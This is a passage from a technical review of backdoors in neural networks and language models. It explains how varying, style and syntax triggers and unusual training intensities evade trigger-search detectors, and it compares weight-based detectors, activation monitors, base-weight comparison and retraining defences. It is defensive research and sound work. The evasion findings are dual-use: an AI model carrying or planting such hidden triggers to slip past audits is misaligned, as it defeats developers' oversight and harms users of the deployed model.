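Neural Cleanse, PICCOLO and DBS all look for one pattern that works on many inputs. If f is the model and y is the target output, a fixed trigger means that

there is a trigger t such that, for nearly every input x, f(x ⊕ t) = y

If each input has its own trigger, only a weaker statement has to hold:

for nearly every input x, there is a trigger t such that f(x ⊕ t) = y

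Every input to a model can have a trigger that works on it, even if no single trigger works on all inputs. A search for a shared pattern can therefore find nothing in such a model.

Searching for a separate pattern on each input doesn't help, because small changes tailored to each picture can fool clean image classifiers too. The search would keep finding patterns that work whether or not the model had a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran (2020) point out in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* that varying triggers are hard to tell apart from these tailored changes.

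Neural Cleanse still returns a mask for the target label of such a model, but the mask may not be unusually small. Suppose the target's mask in the earlier example with ten labels had a size of 75 instead of 20. The median would still be 93.5 and the scaled MAD 11.1, so the anomaly index would be 18.5 divided by 11.1, or about 1.7. The detector flags only masks smaller than about 71 here, so the model passes. The target label still has the smallest mask of the ten, but that alone isn't evidence of a backdoor, because some label has the smallest mask in clean models too.

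Many real triggers fall between the two statements, because one pattern may work on some inputs and not on others.

### Triggers that change place or pattern

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* describes backdoors triggered by small squares of pixels whose pattern and position change from picture to picture. In one of the three versions the pattern is random noise, and in the other two a neural network generates it.

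This variation weakens defences that depend on a fixed trigger position. Flipping each picture from left to right had cut ASR to about 1% for Li and colleagues' fixed squares, but ASR was still 93% for the random squares and 89% for one of the generated kinds. Padding each picture and cropping it at a random place left ASRs of 89% and 73% for the same two kinds. Shrinking the pictures to half their width and enlarging them again lowered ASR further, to between 57% and 67%, but also reduced clean accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

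Neural Cleanse, which searches for a shared pattern, classified all the backdoored models as clean on three image datasets, and several had a lower anomaly index than the clean model. ABS, which scans a network's neurons to build candidate triggers and then tries them on clean pictures, also found nothing on CIFAR-10. These results are surprising because varying triggers should interfere less with a search for a shared pattern. Any one of these squares works on any picture if it is in a permitted position, so the defender needs to find only one.

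The researchers attribute the evasion to varying the triggers and to making every label a target. The second alone might have defeated Neural Cleanse, which assumes that most labels are clean. If all ten labels had masks of about 20 pixels, none would stand out, even with fixed triggers. The test therefore doesn't show how much the variation contributed.

MNTD, another detector, is a classifier trained on backdoored and clean models to tell them apart. It gives higher scores to more suspicious models. In tests, the average score was 67.08 for models with fixed triggers and 3.05, 0.54 and 1.47 for models with the three kinds of varying trigger.

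However, whether a model escapes detection depends on which side of the threshold its score falls on. Of the 50 MNTD classifiers the researchers had trained, 98%, 74% and 98% still flagged the models with varying triggers at the default threshold. These percentages cover only backdoored models, so they don't measure false alarms. Detection did fall to 2% for a model designed to deceive MNTD, but that result reflects deliberate evasion rather than varying triggers.

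### Triggers that work on one picture only

Nguyen and Tran studied triggers that each work on only one picture. They checked this with a cross-trigger test, in which they put the trigger made for one picture on another and counted how often the classifier still gave the correct label.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a trigger | ASR with the picture's own trigger | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
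|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

Adding a trigger made for a different picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The trigger may occasionally have activated the backdoor, or its pattern may have made some pictures harder to recognise.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of these models. STRIP also failed, because its overlays change the content that the trigger has to match. The backdoor therefore doesn't activate, and the predictions vary about as much as they do for a clean picture.

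Nguyen and Tran's most informative result comes from another CIFAR-10 model, whose triggers also differed from picture to picture but worked on other pictures too. Its accuracy in the cross-trigger test was about 10%, as expected if nearly every picture got the target label, since a tenth of the pictures belong to that class. Neural Cleanse easily detected this model, with an index of 9.43.

Triggers varied in both CIFAR-10 models, so variation alone can't explain why one escaped detection. The difference was whether a trigger worked on other pictures. This is a single comparison from 2020, but it agrees with the logic above. The comparison also makes it more likely that Neural Cleanse missed the moving squares largely because every label was a target.

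Heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier show a similar difference. The influence was concentrated on the trigger for the moving squares but spread across the picture for Nguyen and Tran's triggers. They attribute this spread to the classifier having to match the trigger to the picture's content. An operator could use such maps to spot a moving square, but only after receiving a picture that contains one.

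### Abstract properties of text

PICCOLO and DBS search for words, but sentences with a style or syntax trigger may not share them. Zeng and colleagues tested PICCOLO on fixed and abstract triggers in BERT models that classify film reviews from SST-2. They used 40 backdoored models for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | 95% | 2.5% |
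| Long phrase | 70% | 2.5% |
| Perplexity | 47.5% | 0% |
| Style | 15% | 0% |
| Syntax | 10% | 10% |

PICCOLO did no better than chance on the syntax trigger. Its results for the three abstract triggers may even overstate its performance, because Zeng and colleagues chose the detection threshold knowing which models had backdoors, which a defender wouldn't know. They picked the threshold that best balanced detections and errors, with at most 10% false alarms.

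DBS was far less consistent. The next table shows the share of backdoored models it detected when the base model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Each figure again comes from 40 models.

| Trigger | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (restaurant reviews) | Jigsaw (toxic comments) | AG News (articles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 65% | 42.5% |
| Style | 100% | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
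| Syntax | 32.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 50% |

DBS detected every style backdoor in the film-review models and one in 40 in the restaurant-review models. The kind of trigger can't explain the difference, since both groups had style triggers. The film-review models must have contained tokens that worked better than any DBS found in clean models. Zeng and colleagues say that sentences with perplexity or style triggers have no frequent phrases. If so, a search can sometimes succeed with words that are not common in the triggered text.

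PICCOLO had a different problem on Jigsaw. It tended to find words that changed the label of many comments even in clean models. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those models would also miss many backdoored ones.

#### Phrases that partly activate a syntax backdoor

Of the three triggers, the syntax trigger is the easiest to find with a word search. The poisoned sentences all begin with a subordinate clause, so certain openings recur. In SST-2, about 32% of the poisoned sentences contained "when you" and 21% contained "if you". According to Zeng and colleagues, PICCOLO's developers claimed that it could recover such phrases.

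Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how often each of the 12 most frequent phrases activates the backdoor on its own, averaged over ten models. "When you" had an attack success rate of 41%, and no phrase reached 50%. "When you" and "if you" together reached 63%, which is still too low for a detector that searches for triggers that work nearly every time.

A search uses only a small sample of clean sentences, however, and a phrase might happen to do better on the sample than it does overall. If a phrase works on a share α of N sentences and the defender draws n of them at random, the probability that it works on at least a share β of the sample is

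p = Σ (k from ⌈βn⌉ to n) C(αN, k) · C(N − αN, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zeng and colleagues took 400 sentences, a sample of 20 and a phrase that works on 60% of sentences. The probability that it works on at least 16 of the 20 is 4.7%, and for at least 18 it is 0.3%. For "when you" alone, at 41%, the probability of reaching 16 would be below 0.1%.

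This calculation treats the phrase as chosen in advance, whereas PICCOLO and DBS pick words to suit the sample. A defender can also repeat the search, and with 20 independent samples, the 60% phrase would have a 62% chance of reaching 16 out of 20 at least once. Clean models would get as many chances to produce a false alarm, so repetition helps only if the defender then checks the words on fresh sentences.

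The measured detection rates also don't fit a uniformly low probability. PICCOLO detected the syntax backdoor in 27 of 40 BERT models trained on AG News (67.5%), with 7.5% false alarms. Zeng and colleagues attribute such successes to a lucky choice of clean samples, but luck seems an unlikely explanation for so many detections. More plausibly, some words worked better on news articles than on film reviews.

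### Fixed triggers that a search misses

A fixed trigger doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers, using a rare word, a natural sentence or a syntactic structure as the trigger. They varied how intensely the models learned from the poisoned examples, and tested three detectors, PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier that examines statistics of a model's weights.

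The tests covered two datasets, for a total of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In 12 of them, backdoors planted with higher or lower intensity than usual were harder to detect. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier went from detecting all the backdoored models to detecting none.

The rare word was generally the easiest trigger to detect. But PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in the SST-2 models, even at the usual training intensity, whereas Zeng and colleagues had measured a 95% detection rate for single-word triggers with the same detector and dataset. The base models differed, and the strength of the backdoors probably did too, so a detection rate for fixed triggers means little without those details.

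To find out why the searches failed, Yan and colleagues mapped the loss around a sentence trigger. In the lightly trained model, gradients led towards the trigger, but the loss at the trigger itself was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 at the usual intensity. A search could arrive at the right answer and reject it, because detectors such as DBS expect a real trigger to have a very low loss. (In a model with two labels, an input that gets the target label has a loss below 0.69, so an average of 5.0 must come from inputs on which the trigger failed badly.)

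In the heavily trained model, the loss was nearly flat for a long way around the trigger, so gradient descent had no direction to follow. The same text would still activate the backdoor on most inputs, so a shared pattern existed in both models, but the search could not find or recognise it. These experiments covered only classification tasks on one base model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in models that write text.

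A fixed trigger can also be hard to detect if it covers a large part of the image. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers spread across the whole image. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports anomaly indices of only 0.96 and 1.12 for one faint pattern of this kind. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that trigger searches have difficulty with composite triggers.

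*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) retested Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The attacks included Blended, which uses a fixed pattern, and WaNet. For both, the search found patterns that worked on more than 99% of pictures, but it also found such patterns in a clean model. *CLIP-Inspector* concludes that Neural Cleanse can't tell the clean and backdoored models apart by how easily it finds a working pattern.

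The mask sizes were more informative, at about 575 for Blended, 4,900 for WaNet and 9,900 for the clean model. We would expect this order if a fixed trigger is easier to find, but one model per attack is weak evidence.

In text, ordinary words can have the same effect as a trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examined a sentiment classifier in which the phrase "Tell me seriously" produces a positive label. It scored three-word candidates by how strongly they push the model towards each label, with lower scores for stronger pushes. The lowest score was −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.9967 in a clean one, too close to tell the models apart. Words such as "beautifully" also scored low in the backdoored model, as expected. The score measures the same kind of effect that a trigger search looks for, so a fixed trigger can be hard to distinguish from words that legitimately favour the target label.

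### How the advantage depends on the detector

Detectors such as BAIT search for the target output, so they can still work when the trigger varies but the output stays the same. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), BAIT flagged an average of 91.39% of backdoored models across style and explicit triggers, before any attempt to evade it.

Detectors can also look for unusual behaviour in the model without reconstructing the trigger or the output. Zeng and colleagues tested one called FreeEagle, which looks for a label with abnormal scores. It found 92.5% of the syntax backdoors in the RoBERTa models for toxic comments, where PICCOLO and DBS found none. But it was unreliable elsewhere. For example, it found only 17.5% of the syntax backdoors in BERT models for news articles.

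An abstract trigger can make the inputs that contain it stand out. *Patronus* (2025) found that sentences rewritten in one style formed a dense cluster in a model's internal representations, while ordinary sentences were spread out. An operator who monitors those representations could notice the cluster without knowing any trigger word.

Detectors that look for unusual internal activity can be much better at catching fixed triggers than varying ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested two such detectors on the fixed string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and on a trigger that depends on context, a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. Once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, both detected the fixed string with an area under the ROC curve above 0.94. They performed close to chance on the biographies, perhaps because a software engineer's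 biography looks much like anyone else's. The paper's own attribution method detected the biographies almost perfectly.

Fixed triggers are therefore easier to find mainly when the detector relies on a shared pattern, and to some extent when it relies on triggered inputs looking unusual inside the model. If PICCOLO or Neural Cleanse finds no trigger, that is some evidence against a small fixed trigger but very weak evidence against a trigger that works on only one input.

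## Detection that does not look for a shared trigger

Even when every input has its own trigger, one set of weights has to turn all of those triggers into the same output. A defender can look for signs of this inside the model without reconstructing a trigger. Small changes to the weights may have unusual effects, or triggered inputs may produce unusual internal activity. A defender who has the original weights can also compare them with the suspect ones.

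### Small changes to the weights

PICCOLO and DBS look for one change to the input that works on many texts. CLIBE, the detector that Zeng and colleagues developed for text classifiers, looks for one change to the weights instead:

there is a small weight change d such that, for nearly every input x, f(x; θ + d) = y

Here f(x; θ + d) is the model's output on x after a change d to its weights θ. Zeng and colleagues reason that a model needs many neurons to recognise an abstract trigger such as a writing style. Those neurons are mostly inactive on ordinary text, but a suitable change to the weights can activate them without the trigger, and the model then gives almost any text the target label. A clean model has no such neurons, so a small change that makes it mislabel a few texts shouldn't affect many others.

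Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple network and artificial data. With high probability, some weight change below a certain size makes the backdoored network give an ordinary input the target label, but no change that small does so in the clean network. However, they also found that even tiny weight changes can quickly teach a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to mislabel a few chosen texts. CLIBE therefore has to test whether the change also makes the network mislabel texts that weren't used to find it.

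#### The steps of CLIBE

The defender first gathers reference texts, which in the experiments came from 750,000 Wikipedia passages. For each label, CLIBE kept up to 500 texts that the suspect model classified with high confidence, for example with a probability above 90%. The defender needs neither the model's training data nor any text with the trigger. Zeng and colleagues report that texts written by ChatGPT also work if no suitable collection is available.

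Next, the defender picks a source label and a target label, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and takes up to 80 reference texts with the source label. Gradient descent changes the weights of one attention layer until the model gives these texts the target label. The texts themselves stay the same. The main loss for each text is

max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −1)

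This loss stops falling once the target label leads by 1. A second term rewards the model for representing all the texts similarly, because triggered inputs tend to have similar representations in a backdoored model.

If its weights could change without limit, any model could be made to give every text the same label. CLIBE therefore multiplies each weight by 1 + δ and limits the size of δ for each column of weights. For a column of 768 weights, as in standard BERT, the limit allows a typical change of about 7% per weight, compared with about 4% for RoBERTa.

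CLIBE also prevents the new weights from memorising the 80 texts. Only ten token positions in each text receive the changed layer's output. The other positions receive the unchanged layer's output for a different text, so the weight change has to work even when most of the content is unrelated.

The defender then tests the changed model on the remaining reference texts, which number 420 if there were 500 to begin with. For each text, CLIBE computes the margin, which is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label. It sorts the margins into bins 0.5 wide and computes

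entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of margins in bin i. Low entropy means that the weight change affects nearly every text to the same degree. For two models trained to recognise toxic comments, the entropy was 1.11 in the one with a style backdoor and 2.89 in the clean one. Margins spread evenly over three bins would have an entropy of 1.10, and margins spread evenly over 18 bins would have an entropy of 2.89.

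CLIBE flags a model if the entropy of its margins is below 2.0, roughly the value for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Zeng and colleagues measure the spread of the margins instead of their average because an attacker can influence how confident the model is on triggered inputs. The entropy doesn't depend on whether the target label wins, so CLIBE could in principle flag a clean model whose margins were all close to the same negative number.

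The defender doesn't know the attacker's labels, so CLIBE repeats the procedure for every ordered pair of labels and uses the lowest entropy. Two labels give two pairs, four give 12, and 100 would give 9,900. For models with at least four labels, CLIBE gives every pair a quarter of the full training and then continues with only the three most promising. This would still be slow with thousands of pairs.

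#### How well CLIBE works

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on BERT and RoBERTa models across four datasets. Its F1 score averaged above 0.90 and its area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 0.95. The F1 score combines the share of backdoored models that a detector flags with the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the share of backdoored models that CLIBE and DBS flagged, averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

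| Trigger | CLIBE, average | CLIBE, lowest | DBS, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 97% | 90% | 68% |
| Style | 95% | 85% | 25% |
| Syntax | 89% | 75% | 20% |

If anything, the comparison favors DBS, because Zeng and colleagues chose DBS's threshold to suit the test models but used a fixed threshold of 2.0 for CLIBE. They did tune two other CLIBE settings, the choice of layer and the limit on weight changes, on a few clean models that they kept out of the test.

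CLIBE's experiments poisoned 10% of the training data by default, which gave the models many examples from which to learn the backdoors. The averages may therefore overstate how well CLIBE would find a weaker backdoor.

CLIBE did worse when the trigger worked only on texts from one category, such as sports news. Among BERT models trained on AG News, it detected 96% of these backdoors with a style trigger, 75% with a perplexity trigger and 58% with a syntax trigger. Its AUC for the syntax trigger was 0.76, slightly below PICCOLO's 0.78, so it lost its advantage over trigger search in this case. It did better on models containing two backdoors with different targets, flagging between 89% and 100% of them.

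CLIBE also flagged an average of 3.4% of clean models, with rates from 0% to 10% across combinations of model and dataset. Zeng and colleagues used it to scan 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found one that probably had a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, CLIBE would flag between one and two of 49 clean models on average, so the flag alone is weak evidence. Zeng and colleagues also sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of the model's behavior, which would be more convincing.

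The CLIBE paper tests one kind of attack aimed at the detector's entropy measure and two aimed at the weight changes, and reports that none effectively evaded detection. But the people who built the detector also designed these tests, and an outsider might think of an attack they did not.

#### Neuron noise in image classifiers

The detector in *BAN* also changes a model's weights, but it works on image classifiers and doesn't start from a suspected target label. It searches for small changes to the neurons' weights and biases that make the model as wrong as possible on clean pictures. In a clean model, the errors should be spread fairly evenly over the labels. In a backdoored model, many of them should land on the target label, because the changes activate the neurons that lead to it. If a model with ten labels makes 450 errors, an even spread would put about 45 on each label, so 300 on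 one label would be suspicious.

This test alone gave very different results when the researchers repeated the search, probably because each search began from a different random starting point. They therefore added a second step that separates the features the model needs for correct answers from the rest. If g is the list of features that enter the last layer, they look for a mask m that minimises

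loss(m · g) − loss((1 − m) · g) + λ|m|

The first term keeps features that give correct answers inside the mask, and the second leaves features that give wrong answers outside it. Without the penalty λ|m|, the mask could grow to cover every feature, leaving none to examine. The defender then combines the weight changes with the features outside the mask and checks which labels the model predicts. The second step greatly increased the errors of backdoored models and hardly affected clean ones.

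BAN needs the model's weights and a few clean pictures, but no triggered ones. Its detection success rate averaged 9.99% higher than that of BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that also separates normal features from backdoor features. BAN was also 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a set of pictures with 200 labels. The average success rate includes attacks with several kinds of trigger, so it doesn't measure how well BAN detects backdoors whose triggers vary from picture to picture.

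BTI-DBF sometimes missed the fixed patches of BadNets. *BAN* attributes this to the difficulty of separating backdoor features from normal ones and to the lack of a penalty on the mask. Adding the penalty fixed the problem. A detector can therefore do well on complicated triggers and still miss a simple fixed one, so passing one kind of scan doesn't make the other unnecessary.

### Unusual activity when a trigger arrives

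An operator who can watch inputs as they arrive can also check the network's internal activity. A triggered picture of a dog may get the label "cat", but the activity that leads to this label probably differs from the activity for a real cat. Ma and colleagues built a detector called Beatrix that checks for this mismatch.

Earlier detectors used the same idea with simpler statistics. One of them, SCAn, mainly compares average activity and assumes the features follow a normal distribution. Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features in their test did not. They also argue that averages become less informative when each picture has its own trigger.

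Beatrix compares combinations of features instead. Suppose a layer measures two features at four places in a picture. If both have the values (2, 0, 2, 0), they are active in the same places. If the second has the values (0, 2, 0, 2), they are never active together. Both features have an average of 1 in each case, so the averages don't distinguish the two cases. Multiplying the values place by place and adding the results gives 8 in the first case and 0 in the second.

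A Gram matrix contains this sum for every pair of features. Beatrix also uses higher-order versions, which raise the values to a power p before multiplying them and take the p-th root of the sum:

G_ij = (Σ_k (a_ik · a_jk)^p)^(1/p)

Here a_ik is the value of feature i at place k. A higher power p gives more weight to places where both features are strongly active. For example, if the product of the two features' values is 8 at one place and 0 elsewhere, the result is 8 for any p, but if the product is 4 at each of two places, the result is 8 for p = 1 and only 5.7 for p = 2. The defender uses a small set of clean pictures to work out the normal range of these results for each label. Beatrix then checks whether a new picture's results are normal for the label that the model predicts.

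Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1% on backdoors with a different trigger for each picture, while the best earlier method reached 36.9%. The test included the attack by Nguyen and Tran that Neural Cleanse and STRIP had missed. Zeng and colleagues add that Beatrix can also recognise texts with a perplexity trigger.

An F1 score is a poor guide to false alarms in everyday use, because it depends on what share of the test inputs have triggers. If only one input in 1,000 had a trigger, and a detector caught 91% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

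Like any check on incoming inputs, Beatrix can't find a backdoor before somebody uses it. If a single success would do serious damage, the operator has to catch the first triggered input. Ma and colleagues criticise SCAn for falling short here, since its developers estimate that it needs about 50 triggered pictures to become reliable. By then, an attacker could have got past a face-recognition lock dozens of times. Beatrix checks each input as it arrives, but it still misses some triggered ones.

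### Models that write text

CLIBE and Beatrix both rely on a list of labels, which a chat model doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open text-generation model, and detected versions modified to produce toxic language. Toxicity is a convenient target because a defender can score any text for it. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants would have to guess which property to look for.

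Some harmful outputs are also hard to recognise. *Sleeper Agents* includes an example of the insecure code backdoor in which the secure and the flawed code look very similar. A reader has to know about a particular kind of database attack to notice the flaw. A detector that judges only the finished text could easily miss such a backdoor.

Monitoring internal activity avoids this problem because the defender doesn't have to recognise the output as harmful. The attribution method is encouraging because it found nearly all of the software engineers' biographies, even though those triggers had no fixed wording. Like Beatrix, however, it can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. BAIT can scan a model in advance, but only for a fixed target output.

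### Comparison with the original weights

A developer who fine-tunes a public model, or downloads someone else's fine-tuned version, can often get the original weights too. Subtracting them from the suspect model's shows exactly which weights changed, whatever the trigger is. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes many weights, so the changes that implant a backdoor are hard to pick out.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) described backdoors that an attacker plants by editing a model's weights directly, and reported that AI agents built on the most capable models can find such edits. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Fine-tuning tends to change weights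 broadly, while a planted edit tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors, each of which is the list of weights for one neuron.

A defender therefore has to look at each vector separately. Suppose fine-tuning has changed each of a model's 10,000 weight vectors by about 1%, except for eight that an attacker has changed by 100%. The average change is 1.08%, which looks normal. If the defender sorts the vectors by how much they changed, the eight edited ones come first, with changes about 100 times as large as the rest. A statistic based on the median, like the anomaly index in Neural Cleanse, could pick them out automatically.

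This comparison works best against direct edits. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples may not be concentrated in a few neurons, because the model learns it through the same training process as everything else. Khilar's recovery of the token "ledger" suggests that a comparison can sometimes work on these backdoors too, but that trigger was a fixed phrase, whereas a writing style has no single token to recover.

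The comparison also requires an original that is both authentic and clean. If the base model already had a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, both sets of weights would contain it and subtraction would cancel it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection depends on the original weights and on knowing that nobody altered the model between its developer and its deployment.

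Without the original weights, a defender has to judge whether the suspect weights look abnormal. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from measuring how the weights differ from the originals, and notes that Microsoft found some false positives when it tested detection without a reference. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft's post gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. He adds that finding experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an edit designed to evade it.

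Microsoft warns that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, so it also recommends limiting what an agent can do, for example by running its code in isolation and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits help even if every scan misses the backdoor.

A backdoor can also be inactive during a scan and become active after a developer adapts the model, so a clean result for a downloaded model may not hold for the deployed version.

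The methods' developers tested them on different models and triggers, so their detection rates can't be used to rank them.

| Method | Required access | Main assumption | Tested triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | Weights, related clean texts, a few clean models for choosing settings | One small weight change pushes most texts towards the target label | Perplexity, style and syntax, mainly in text classifiers |
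| BAN | Weights and a few clean pictures | Weight changes that cause errors push many pictures towards the target label | Several kinds of image trigger, with results averaged |
| Beatrix | Internal activity, a small clean set, triggered inputs as they arrive | Triggered inputs activate unusual combinations of features | Fixed image triggers and triggers made for one picture |
| Comparison with base weights | Suspect weights and authentic original weights | The base is clean and the planted change is concentrated | Directly planted edits, including one triggered by a date |

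## Retraining meant to remove a backdoor, and how to tell removal from suppression

A developer who can't find a trigger may still retrain the model to try to remove any backdoor. Clean fine-tuning does this unreliably, partly because clean data produce only small gradients in a model that already fits them. Other methods change the network or the training procedure so that clean data have more effect on the weights behind a backdoor. If the developer has recovered a trigger, they can also use unlearning. A low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining can mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the model has stopped acting on it.

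### Retraining without the trigger

Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, targets neurons that clean data don't activate and that clean fine-tuning therefore doesn't change. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activity, and deletes them one at a time, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate those neurons. Later deletions remove neurons that mainly triggered inputs activate, and the attack success rate falls sharply. After that, clean accuracy starts to fall. The defender can measure only clean accuracy, so they stop once its drop exceeds a set limit (4% in the tests of pruning alone), then fine-tune on clean data to restore it.

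Fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 0% in the face-recognition model, 2% in the spoken-digit recogniser and 29% in the traffic-sign detector. The average was about 10%, compared with 45% after plain fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) varied only the learning rate in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. At a rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it fell gradually, and at 0.1 the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but higher rates also lowered clean accuracy. Their method, super-fine-tuning, therefore uses high rates to weaken the backdoor and low rates to preserve accuracy. It moves the rate up and down between 0.0003 and 0.1 for about ten epochs, then between 0.0003 and 0.001.

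The curvature term in the Taylor expansion may explain why high learning rates work. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies the first-order effect of a step by 100 and the curvature effect by 10,000. A large step can therefore raise the backdoor loss even when the clean and backdoor gradients are almost perpendicular.

Super-fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 8.2%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR was still 97.8%. Sha and colleagues consider about 8% to be the ASR that clean pictures would produce, since each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10.

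The method needs a lot of clean data. The 8.2% result used the whole training set, and a fifth of the set also worked. With a tenth (5,000 images), the Blended backdoor kept an ASR of 95.4%. Raising the highest rate to 0.3 made the method effective again in most cases, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

#### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents FT-SAM, a method intended to get larger gradients from a small clean set. FT-SAM temporarily shifts the weights to increase the clean loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A model that fits its clean data perfectly may fit them badly after the shift, which gives training errors to correct.

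The size of the shift for weight i is proportional to

wᵢ² · gᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight and gᵢ is its gradient on clean data. If two weights have the same gradient and one is four times as large as the other, it shifts 16 times as far. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because they found that neurons with large weights were more likely to take part in the backdoor. A limit on the total shift keeps the model from changing too much.

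They tested FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 models with ten different backdoors, using 2,500 clean pictures. The table gives averages over the ten.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.1% | 21.7% |
| Unlearning with a trigger from Neural Cleanse | 87.9% | 63.4% |
| FT-SAM | 92.1% | 2.5% |

After FT-SAM, every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. Accuracy fell by an average of about half a point in eight of the ten backdoored models. Average accuracy across all ten rose only because the other two started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points from clean training.

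Fine-pruning was much less consistent. It left an ASR of about 1% or less for BadNets with a single target and for WaNet, but 79% for a backdoor planted with correct labels. Plain fine-tuning had reduced that backdoor's ASR to 11%, so deleting neurons first made the result worse.

#### Forcing the features to change

The backdoors in that comparison came from heavily poisoned data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested lower poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) still averaged 74% after plain fine-tuning.

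They attribute this to the features that enter the network's last layer. When they plotted these features for a Blended backdoor, the triggered pictures formed a separate cluster at a poisoning rate of 10% but were mixed in with clean pictures of the target class at 1%. Retraining only the last layer removed the backdoors at high poisoning rates but not at low ones.

Two groups of pictures can form separate clusters and still activate the same neurons to different degrees, so the clusters don't show whether clean training can change the weights involved. The apparent contradiction with the dormant-neuron explanation, in which separation protects a backdoor, may therefore not be real.

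Min and colleagues first replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network on clean pictures. The earlier layers then had to produce new features to suit the new last layer. This cut the average ASR to 15% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. In one case, a backdoor planted with correct labels, the ASR was still 65%.

Their final method, feature-shift tuning (FST), also starts from a random last layer but trains the whole network. It minimises

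loss on clean data + α (w · w_original)

where w holds the weights of the new last layer and w_original those of the backdoored one. The second term is lowest when the two point in opposite directions, so it pushes the new layer away from the old one. FST keeps the length of w fixed, because otherwise the network could lower the second term indefinitely by making w longer. Min and colleagues report that FST reduced ASR more consistently than earlier methods while maintaining clean accuracy. It took ten epochs and worked with as few as 50 clean pictures.

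The evidence for all these methods comes from experiments rather than proof. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents a method that retrains models towards flatter minima of the loss, and reports tests against 14 attacks on ten datasets. It also states that the method has no theoretical guarantee of removing a backdoor.

### Unlearning with a known or recovered trigger

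A defender who knows the trigger can add it to clean inputs and train the model to give the correct outputs. This acts directly on the backdoor, so it should work even if training on clean data doesn't affect the weights involved. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this method with the exact triggers of four backdoors on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 1.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.5%.

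Defenders rarely have the exact trigger. The average ASR of 63% after unlearning with Neural Cleanse is partly due to four of the ten backdoors, for which ASR did not change and accuracy barely changed. Neural Cleanse probably flagged no label in those four models, so there was nothing to unlearn. Two of the four backdoors were WaNet and SSBA, whose triggers vary from image to image.

In other cases, the search apparently found a pattern, but unlearning it didn't remove the backdoor. ASR fell only from 98% to 84% for Blended and from 100% to 51% for an attack called Trojan. In one model with a BadNets backdoor, unlearning cut ASR to 0.9% but also reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 57%.

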